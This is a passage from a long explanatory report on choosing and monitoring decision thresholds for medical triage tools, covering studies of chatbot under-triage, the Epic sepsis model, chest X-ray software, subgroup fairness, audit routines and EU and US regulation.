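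| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| All four | 33 of 64 (52%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Testing only the asthma patient would have given an under-triage rate of 88%, and testing only the diabetic patient 16%. A reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that it limits the precision of the estimate. They then tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 gives an under-triage rate of 17%. The extra test was on January 27, possibly on a newer version of the product.

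These percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers picked. In the test, though, the product gave dangerous advice about a serious asthma attack more than half the time.

The researchers argue that their rates are probably a lower bound, since real users give less complete information than a tidy vignette does. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, as ChatGPT Health did better on the diabetic patient when it had no measurements, perhaps because the fairly stable vital signs looked reassuring when they were included.

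### Whether ChatGPT Health recognised the danger

One explanation for the misses is a gap in medical knowledge. Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, asks in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* whether the model had enough training on uncommon but dangerous conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly suggest that training data contain few cases at the extremes, which would pull the model's answers towards the middle of the scale.

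The other explanation is a strict threshold, and the reasons the product gave seem to fit it. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then gave reassurance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetic case, it named early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These answers don't establish that a strict threshold was the cause, because the model may have learned to recognize ketoacidosis without learning that even mild cases need emergency treatment.

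The breakdown by specialty implies that ChatGPT Health sent a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses. The patient had Bell's palsy, which the physicians had placed at level C, but sudden facial weakness can also mean a stroke, so the error is understandable. The product sent the asthma patient there in only 4 of 32 responses. If one threshold produced both results, the facial weakness must have scored higher than the asthma attack. Any threshold lenient enough to catch the asthma attack in most responses would also have flagged the facial weakness in nearly all of them. The fault was therefore at least partly in how the product ranked patients.

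Its stated confidence did not help identify its errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers about the same vignette were right.

ChatGPT Health also has a separate alarm, a banner that links to a US crisis line when a user seems at risk of suicide. The researchers tested it on 14 vignettes, and it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. It appeared in 17% of the responses about patients who had thought of a method, which is a sign of greater danger, and in 20% of the others. These rates suggest that the alerts were closer to unrelated to risk than "inverted relative to clinical risk", as Mount Sinai's release describes them. In one vignette, the banner appeared in every response when the prompt had no laboratory results and in none when it included normal results. A lower threshold would produce more banners, but it wouldn't correct the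 weak link between the banner and the patient's danger.

### Stating a cost ratio in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues reused these vignettes to test whether an unstated cost ratio could explain the misses. They could not rerun ChatGPT Health, because the version Mount Sinai tested is no longer publicly available and OpenAI has not disclosed its hidden instructions or safeguards. Instead, they tested GPT-5-mini, which the product reportedly ran on, and five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They ran each model at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

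The main analysis used the 64 emergency cases and the 512 clear non-emergencies. All the models ranked these cases well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99, but their advice differed. In its published answers, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with a false-positive rate of about 10%. With no stated ratio, the models from the other families in the main comparison caught between 94% and 100%, with false-positive rates from 12% to 28%.

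Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an implicit preference against referring people, and less from an inability to recognise emergencies. The results for ChatGPT Health only partly support this. Its false-positive rate was barely lower than that of the strictest of the other models, yet it caught about half as many emergencies. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread for both groups, a model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 catches about 85% of emergencies at a false-positive rate of 10%. A threshold strict enough to reduce recall to 48% would cut the false-positive rate to about 1%. ChatGPT Health was therefore well below the ROC curve, as the researchers acknowledge, and they suggest that it may not have followed a consistent cost ratio.

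Prompting GPT-5-mini with a ratio of 5 or 10 raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50% without increasing unnecessary referrals. A looser threshold normally adds false alarms, so part of the gain must have another cause, possibly the simpler question. Yamin and colleagues asked for a yes or no, whereas ChatGPT Health had to write an explanation and choose among four levels.

A second analysis fits the threshold explanation better. It covered 1,248 cases, including borderline ones, and counted 640 as emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught 42% of these with a false-positive rate of 8%. The models at their highest reasoning setting had areas under the ROC curve of 0.88 to 0.94. By the same bell-curve estimate, the lowest area implies a recall of about 60% at that false-positive rate. This is 18 percentage points above ChatGPT Health's recall, compared with a gap of 37 points in the main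 analysis. But physicians had accepted a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours for 448 of the 640 cases, so many of the "misses" were acceptable answers.

#### Default ratios

Yamin and colleagues also fitted a ratio to each model's advice when the prompt stated none. These default ratios put moderate to strong weight on avoiding missed emergencies, and they changed with the reasoning setting as well as the model. A company that turns down the reasoning to save computing costs could therefore change how many emergencies its chatbot misses without changing the model.

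None of these defaults favoured avoiding referrals, so when GPT-5-mini answered the plain question, it was not as strict as ChatGPT Health. The difference may come from OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT Health, from the four-letter format or from something else that outsiders can't inspect.

#### Where steering was weak

The researchers then stated seven cost ratios in turn, from 1:100 (an unnecessary referral is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency) to 100:1. The prompt gave the cost of each error and told the model to minimise the expected cost. Most models referred more people as the stated cost of a miss rose, but they followed the ratio with different precision:

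- GPT-5.4 followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed it closely with reasoning turned on. With reasoning off, their fitted ratios hardly moved, whatever the prompt stated.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every setting, but by less than the prompt asked, especially at extreme ratios.

Giving the model a probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results. A service that writes "a miss is 100 times as bad" into its prompt can't assume the model will apply that ratio.

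Yamin and colleagues describe a more dependable method, in which a hospital treats the chatbot's stated probabilities as scores and chooses a threshold using reviewed local cases. Software can then apply the threshold, so the chatbot no longer makes the final decision. The chatbot is then in effect an ordinary classifier, so the hospital needs as many labelled emergencies as it would for any other classifier.

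The evidence that these models rank emergencies well has the same weakness as the original study. The main analysis tests how well they separate four emergency vignettes from 32 others. It leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to rank, so a model could do well on this test and still rank a wider range of illnesses badly.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI welcomed the research, but a spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI said that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety and reliability. The Mount Sinai release reports 40 million daily users, but that appears to be OpenAI's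 number for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had also stated that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The product still has an operating point, because people ask it whether to go to hospital and some go because of its answers.

The objection about conversation is stronger. The prompt prevented ChatGPT Health from asking whether the inhaler had helped or what the patient's blood sugar was. But nobody has shown that a longer conversation would have caught the missed emergencies. In a study by Bean and colleagues, which Ranji describes, a chatbot gave accurate advice by itself, but accuracy fell sharply when members of the public typed in the details. The simulated users described earlier could also talk chatbots out of correct warnings.

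### The same patients in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the result depended on the format of the question. They gave the 60 original vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model got the original prompt, which asks for a letter, and the same prompt without its answer instructions, so that it replied in its own words. Each also got a message with the same facts, rewritten as a patient might put it, and answered it once freely and once with a single letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then read all the free replies and gave each one a letter.

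The table shows how often the answer was to go to the emergency department now. Where the two judging models disagreed, it gives both counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all 16 variants | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free reply | Patient's message, free reply | Patient's message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
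| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models therefore missed 17%, 50% or 21% of the emergencies, depending on how the researchers asked and scored the question. The 35% comes from a single run per model. Accuracy over all 60 vignettes stayed between 79% and 84%. ChatGPT Health scored 80% on the same 60 prompts, so overall accuracy would not have revealed its trouble with asthma.

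In the free replies, every miss was advice that the judges rated level C. For the diabetic patient without measurements, a typical reply said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation, so they often chose C. One judge counted one of the six replies to the original wording as an emergency referral, and the other counted five. A careful reader with a glucose meter would probably reach hospital in time, but someone who skimmed the advice might book an appointment for the next day.

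By a keyword count, 60% of the free replies gave such conditional advice, making going to hospital depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. This supports OpenAI's point that one reply is only the start of a conversation. The Macquarie team didn't test what would happen after the patient answered, and calls a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment.

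#### What the comparison says about the 33 misses

Of the 33 misses, 15 were on the asthma patient without measurements. The six newer models also missed this case most of the time in every format, and the physician who checked the answers did not think it was clearly an emergency. The Mount Sinai team had removed the measurements but kept the emergency label, so these misses may well be due to a flaw in the test.

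The other 18 were about patients with measurements. The newer models sent the patient to hospital in all 24 responses to the original prompt, which had the same four letters. The format therefore can't explain why ChatGPT Health did so much worse. Either GPT-5-mini was weaker than the newer models, or the product's instructions made it stricter.

This split is approximate because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only the plain variant of each vignette, without a reassuring friend or a barrier to care. They didn't test ChatGPT Health themselves, but it missed only one of those four prompts, the asthma case with measurements. They point out that each format produced new responses, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

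Requiring a letter answer can also make advice less urgent. In the team's smaller first study, which used its own version of the asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to give a letter, and in all runs when they could reply freely. Both Claude models recommended the emergency department in every run in either format.

### Softer advice in free replies

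AcuityBench provides a much larger test of the same effect, with 262 clear emergencies among its 527 clear-cut cases. Linzmayer and colleagues ran 12 models on each case in two ways. In one, the model chose among the same four levels as in the Mount Sinai test. In the other, it replied as it would to a user, and a judging model decided which level the reply conveyed. The rates below are shares of all 527 cases:

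| Model | Under-triage, letter | Under-triage, free reply | Over-triage, letter | Over-triage, free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.5% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 2.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 11.5% | 23.8% | 17.9% | 4.7% |

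Every model under-triaged more and over-triaged less when it replied freely, as it would with a stricter threshold. Average accuracy was 71% in one format and 72% in the other, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the free reply was less urgent 91% of the time, on average. In emergencies, replies often started with a softer suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down.

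Some of the shift may come from the scoring. On 132 replies that two researchers also labelled, the judge agreed with one researcher 75% of the time and with the other 84%, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Still, the shift is too consistent across models to be mostly noise. Since users normally get free-text replies, a company that tests its chatbot with multiple-choice questions is likely to overestimate how many emergencies it catches in use.

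With letters, GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate of the 12 models and the third-highest under-triage rate, so it is relatively strict on a broad set of cases when it chooses among four levels. This fits the view that a strict threshold caused some of ChatGPT Health's misses in the Mount Sinai test. In contrast, GPT-5-mini leaned towards referral on Yamin and colleagues' yes-or-no question.

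### Psychiatric emergencies and confident errors

Chatbots can also under-triage emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* gave each chatbot one message of about 560 words per case, containing every fact needed for triage. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. Each time, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

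All 23 missed emergencies had a high confidence rating, so a middle zone based on that rating would have caught none of them. The rating is nearly useless because it was high for 95.6% of all answers that had one.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were more urgent than the correct level, and they recommended immediate assessment for nearly half of the patients who could have waited a day or two. The chatbots were still too cautious when the prompt dropped the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included timing. They then caught 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. Perhaps the free replies in the other tests were softer because the prompts did not require the model to give a time.

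This study gives the clearest evidence that the chatbots' thresholds differ more than their medical judgement does. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency but set different cutoffs between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The researchers wrote a translation rule for each chatbot, which might, for example, convert its "urgent" to "within a week". They fitted the rules on one set of messages and applied them to newly written messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. The rules have not yet been tested on new patients.

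The misses look more like recognition errors. The chatbots often noted that a patient had deteriorated severely or could no longer keep themselves safe, then chose a less urgent level because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. A more lenient threshold might catch some of these patients, but it would also mean immediate assessment for even more people who could wait.

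## Checking and answering for a threshold in use

A triage service may still miss more emergencies than planned after its team has stated the cost ratio, measured the curve and chosen the threshold carefully. The threshold suits the patients and records at the site where the team chose it, and both differ at other sites and change over time. The best-documented example is a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It scores patients on the wards as well as in the emergency department, but a triage threshold can fail in the same ways.

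### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 of the sepsis cases, which gives a recall of 33%, a precision of 12% and a false-positive rate of 17%. All but 183 of those 843 patients had received antibiotics in time anyway, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert could have speeded up.

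Epic had reported better results. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the area under the ROC curve in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

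*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports a different workload at the same threshold of 6 in two county emergency departments in Houston, where the model raised alerts in only 4.9% of 145,885 visits. Precision was 31% if sepsis at any point in the visit counted, but 7.6% if it had to occur within six hours of the alert. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. They then found the threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site. The last three rows below are calculated from their figures.

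| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of patients flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Recall if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have caught more cases by using Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also have raised many more alerts. After a meta-analysis urged hospitals to tailor their operating points, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the current model has built-in tools for local tuning. Those tools are useful, but the four sites had already used them and still needed very different thresholds.

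The last row of the table matters most for triage, which happens in a patient's first hour. Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and no alert could have caught them.

The second version beat the first at every site and every threshold. At Michigan, it flagged about the same share of patients as the first version had in the 2021 study and caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that occurs within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but precision stays low. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August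 2025.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that thresholds also differ within one health system. They tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, which runs nine hospitals in the northeastern US. The threshold that best balanced recall and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those whom staff admitted through the emergency department:

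| | All patients, threshold 9 | Admitted through the emergency department, threshold 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| Recall | 82% | 69% |
| Precision | 11% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 21% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 19% | 32% |

Part of the difference comes from the balancing rule. If it works like Youden's index, it gives a missed case the weight of about 33 false alarms where 2.9% of patients have sepsis, and 9 where 10% do. A hospital that used both thresholds would value a missed case differently in the two groups without having decided to. It also couldn't apply the second threshold at the triage desk, because nobody yet knows which patients will need admission.

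### When the vendor sets the threshold

Companies that sell X-ray-reading software usually set the threshold themselves, and hospitals often can't change it. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, examined how this affected a university hospital in Munich. They measured recall at each possible threshold on 563 selected X-rays that six radiologists had read. They then ran the software on 15,786 routine X-rays to see how many it would flag at each threshold, and had another radiologist read 200 outpatient and 200 inpatient X-rays as a check.

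The table shows the results for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The last two rows are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| | Outpatients, vendor's threshold | Outpatients, lowered | Inpatients, vendor's threshold | Inpatients, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.8% | 87.2% | 76.3% | 93.5% |
| Share of films flagged | 10.6% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| Missed, per 200 films | 25 | 6 | 22 | 6 |
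| False alarms, per 200 films | 3 | 47 | 12 | 36 |

For outpatients, the lower threshold found 19 more effusions and added 44 false alarms, or 2.3 for each extra effusion. For lung nodules in inpatients, raising the threshold instead increased accuracy from 69.5% to 82.5% without reducing recall.

Rudolph and colleagues stopped lowering the threshold when one more percentage point of recall would flag more than one extra percentage point of all films. They call this the upper limit of what is justifiable. At that point, each extra film flagged is no more likely to show an effusion than a film picked at random, so the rule sets the threshold at the base rate, as Youden's index does. This implies that a miss is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm for outpatients and 1.2 times as bad for inpatients. The match with Youden's index is approximate, because recall and the share of films flagged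 came from different sets of X-rays. For a condition where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this limit would be too strict.

A public primary care network in Singapore changed its vendor's threshold. Sim and colleagues (2026), in *How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model*, tested the software on 816 chest X-rays. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised sensitivity from 87.3% to 93.2%, and specificity at the new setting was 71.7%. Their figures imply that specificity was about 85% at the old setting and that half of the X-rays were abnormal. On that basis, the software found 24 more abnormal X-rays at the new setting and raised about 54 more false alarms.

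In the clinic that then used it, the software flagged more films than the test would suggest. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it marked 69.8% of 587 films as abnormal over ten weeks. At the error rates in the test, it would flag about 61% of films if half were abnormal and 41% if a fifth were. Either nearly two-thirds of the clinic's films were abnormal, which seems unlikely in primary care, or the false-positive rate was well above the 28% in the test. Doctors at the clinic felt that the software tended to "overcall", and several waited for the radiologist's report before acting on an abnormal result.

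A radiologist still reads every film, so the clinic can calculate both error rates from its own records and avoid verification bias. It can also recall a patient it sent home with a missed abnormality.

### Unequal miss rates under one threshold

At the vendor's setting, the Munich software missed 24% of effusions in inpatients and 53% in outpatients. The outpatients' effusions may have been smaller and harder to see. A single threshold can produce similar gaps between men and women, or between age or ethnic groups, that an overall recall figure does not show.

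Audits often don't check for this directly. Wong and colleagues compared groups by how common sepsis was, the typical score and the area under the ROC curve, and found no major differences beyond those that sepsis rates explained. Dutta and colleagues report areas of 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. These figures are reassuring about how well the model ranks patients within each group, but they are not miss rates. If the model scored every woman three points too low, the area for women would not change, but more women with sepsis would fall below the threshold. An audit therefore needs to report recall and the false-positive rate for each group at the threshold in use.

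#### Labels in the medical record

A language model's assessment can also depend on how staff have described a patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) announces a study by Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. The researchers used emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three openly available language models whom to see first. All three did well above chance at choosing the patient who deteriorated. The researchers then added details to the records and asked again.

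Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor made the models switch away from the one who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording always did more harm than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent effect.

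Part of the difference between wordings may come from the facts they contain. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe different situations, which a doctor would also assess differently. But the second patient is at higher risk of serious infection, so a model that lowers their priority because of that detail is making a dangerous mistake.

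The models compared patients in pairs, so the study can't show how many emergencies a triage tool with a threshold would miss. Such a tool would miss a patient because of a lower score, and lowering the threshold for everyone would catch that patient only by flagging many other people. It would be better to test whether removing a detail from the record improves the model's ranking, and to leave out details that only distort it. In a study of referrals to joint specialists, *AI assisted rheumatology triage changes referral framing*, a dismissive note from the referring clinician similarly lowered the urgency that models assigned. Race, ethnicity, income and language barriers had no detectable effect.

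#### Sex differences in symptom checkers

*AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* (Yesil, 2026) describes an audit in *Frontiers in Digital Health* that gave three symptom checkers (Ada, Isabel and Docus AI) cases that differed only in the patient's sex, including a suspected heart attack. Yesil reports that the urgency of the advice and the order of the suggested diagnoses sometimes changed. Yesil calls the audit exploratory and gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

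A triage tool can be right to give men and women different advice. At the same age and with the same chest pain, a man may be more likely than a woman to be having a heart attack, and a well-calibrated tool would then give him a higher risk. The difference is a fault if the tool underestimates women's risk, or if its estimates are right but its advice is less cautious for women than for men at the same risk. Distinguishing these possibilities requires outcomes from real patients, because written cases don't show how often such patients turn out to be ill.

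### Separate thresholds for different groups

If the same threshold misses a larger share of emergencies in one group than in others, an obvious remedy is to lower it for that group. Whether this is fair depends on why the miss rates differ.

One possible reason is that the scores are wrong for that group. Suppose a score of 0.10 means a 10% risk for men but a 15% risk for women. A threshold of 0.10 would then flag men at a 10% risk but women only at 15%. Recalibrating the scores for each group, or lowering the threshold for women, would let the service flag both at the same risk. Few people would object to this in principle, but the service needs enough data on each group to be sure the difference is real.

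The scores may also be right on average but less informative for one group. In Nguyen's study, nurses' triage levels ranked patients aged 80 and over less well than those under 65 (areas under the ROC curve of 0.75 and 0.82). If the scores for emergencies and for other patients follow bell curves with the same spread, setting each group's threshold to catch 80% of its emergencies gives a false-positive rate of 33% in the younger group and 46% in the older one. Holding both groups to a 33% false-positive rate instead catches only 69% of emergencies among the older patients.

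The argument for a lower threshold in the older group is that an older person with an emergency should have the same chance of help as a younger one. The argument against it is that the service would send in older patients at a lower risk than younger ones, so older people would make the extra unnecessary visits. If each type of error does the same harm in both groups, a single threshold on calibrated risk does the most good overall. If a missed emergency is more likely to kill an 85-year-old, it should carry more weight relative to an unnecessary visit in that group, which is a medical reason for a lower threshold. The same reasoning could justify a higher threshold if hospital visits do more harm to frail people.

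No choice of thresholds can make every measure equal across patient groups. If two groups have different base rates but the same false-positive and false-negative rates, their precision must differ. A service therefore has to decide which measure to equalise. For emergencies, the best starting point seems to be treating patients at the same risk equally, and checking that recall in each group meets a minimum.

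Medicine already uses separate thresholds for some groups. Many laboratories use a lower cut-off for women in the blood test for heart damage, because healthy women have lower levels than healthy men. By contrast, US kidney specialists recommended in 2021 that laboratories stop adjusting estimates of kidney function for race. Cut-offs based on a measured biological difference have generally been easier to defend than those based on a social category.

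The best remedy is often to improve the score with more information. For example, a heart tracing for everyone with possible symptoms can reduce misses in the worse-served group without treating anyone more leniently. Ashour and colleagues found that studies of triage AI do not fully report calibration or performance at specific thresholds. They call for calibration checks and equity audits in subgroups before routine use.

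### A monitoring routine

A service can find most of these problems with five measures. The numbers below are for the example telehealth service with 10,000 contacts a month, running at point B.

In a **silent trial**, the classifier scores every patient for a few weeks, but staff don't see the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months, covering 198,494 hospital visits and stays, before the health system decided whether to use the sepsis alert. The main advantage is that the classifier cannot influence the outcomes it will be tested against. Sepsis definitions, for example, often depend on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues, who tested the new model after it went live, acknowledge that this may have made it look more accurate.

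The example service needs about three weeks to collect enough emergencies to measure recall, and a similar period afterwards to test its chosen threshold. A service that already relies on an older alert can leave it on and run the new one silently, as long as it accounts for the old alert's continuing influence on staff.

**Counts of alerts.** The share of contacts flagged is available immediately and takes little effort to track. The example service should see about 150 alerts a week, and with chance variation alone the count will usually fall between 128 and 175. A count outside this range two weeks in a row suggests that the patients, the records or the software have changed. A steady count is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a classifier can miss more emergencies while raising an equal number of extra false alarms.

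Each month, clinicians review a random tenth of the unflagged contacts (935). They will find about four missed emergencies if recall is still 80%, and about eight if it has fallen to 60%. One month is too short to distinguish these reliably, but three months would give about 12 or 24. If the service investigates whenever it finds 19 or more misses in a quarter, it would investigate unnecessarily about 4% of the time when recall is still 80%, and detect a fall to 60% about 87% of the time. At five minutes per review, this takes 78 hours of clinicians' time a month.

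**Follow-up of later admissions.** The service links every unflagged contact to hospital admissions and deaths in the following days. Because no contact is left out, this finds rare but serious misses that a sample would not. It also finds people who were well when they made contact and fell ill later, so a clinician has to read the records to tell the two apart. The follow-up should include people who visited an emergency department and went home. Of the 5,832 patients who met one definition of sepsis at Mass General Brigham, 374 had left the emergency department without being admitted to the same hospital.

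Before launch, the service should record which results will lead to a review, who will carry it out and who can change the threshold. It should also list events that require a new check regardless of the results, such as a model update, a change to a chatbot's prompt, a new records system or a new group of patients. For each change, it should record the date, the reason and the expected effect on both error rates.

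| Measure | Expected at point B | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per week | about 150 | below 128 or above 175 for two weeks |
| Precision over a month | 25% | below 21% |
| Missed emergencies in a quarter's random sample | about 12 | 19 or more |
| Recall in any patient group with enough cases | 80% | below a minimum that the service has set |
| Death or intensive care soon after an unflagged contact | rare | review every case |

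A trigger should start an investigation, not move the threshold automatically. Alerts will rise during a bad flu season because more people are ill, and making the threshold stricter in response would miss more of them. If a software update has lowered every score, the service needs to quickly choose and test a new threshold on recent cases.

Commonly tracked performance statistics can fail to show this last problem. Dutta and colleagues calculated the areas under both curves every week and detected no drift, but those areas would stay the same if an update halved every score. Recall at the threshold in use is therefore the figure to watch, with the alert count as an early warning.

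### European rules

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, along with systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to these systems from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on new dates of December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Triage software can belong to both categories, so a developer needs to establish which date applies.

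The Act sets no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate. It requires providers, the companies that place a system on the market, to manage risks, test the system against measures they define in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people. After launch, providers must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Hospitals and other organisations that use the system must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell the provider about risks they find.

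A company could meet the accuracy requirement by reporting an area under the ROC curve, which would not show the operating point. Auditors and buyers should ask for recall and the false-positive rate at the supplied threshold, measured on a population like their own.

Under the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A modification counts as substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Moving the threshold within a range the provider has already tested should therefore be legally safer for a hospital than moving it beyond that range.

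### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates triage software as a medical device, with important exceptions. Software that analyses medical images to alert a specialist has its own category. Developers have to test it with measures such as sensitivity and specificity, include enough cases from important patient groups, and summarise the results in the labelling. Lunit, which makes the Singapore clinic's software, has FDA clearance for a chest X-ray triage product, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings*. At another Singapore hospital, that product had a specificity of 99% for urgent cases, compared with 71.7% for the primary care threshold. Much of the gap is probably due to looking for urgent findings rather than any abnormality.

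Software that advises clinicians without analysing images or signals can fall outside the device rules if the clinician can independently review the reasons for its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA doubted that clinicians would have time to do this in an emergency, and it treated many alerts for time-critical conditions as devices. It relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026. Epic's first sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review before the 2022 guidance.

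A developer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Lowering the threshold changes the rates of both missed emergencies and false alarms, so it could easily require one. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed developers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the developer can then make those changes without applying again. A plan could, for instance, allow a threshold to move between 0.10 and 0.20 if recall on recent local cases stays above 90%.

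These duties fall on manufacturers. A hospital that chooses among settings the cleared product offers is using the product as intended. Under both European and American rules, a hospital can most easily secure a local choice of threshold before purchase, when it can ask the developer to test and document a range of thresholds.

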